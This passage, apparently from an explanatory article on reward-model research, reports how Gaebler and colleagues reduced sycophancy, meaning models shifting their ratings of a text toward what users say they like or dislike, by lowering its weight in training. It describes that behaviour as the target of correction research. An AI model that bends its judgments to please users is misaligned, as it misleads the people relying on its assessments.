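Gaebler and colleagues corrected sycophancy in a similar way, by lowering its weight while holding the others fixed. Models trained with a stronger penalty changed their ratings of a text much less when users said they liked or disliked it, even for kinds of text that weren't in the training data. The researchers also tried forbidding positive weights on undesirable behaviour during fitting and got broadly similar results. In principle, that method has the same weakness as deleting the criterion, because related criteria can take over some of its weight.
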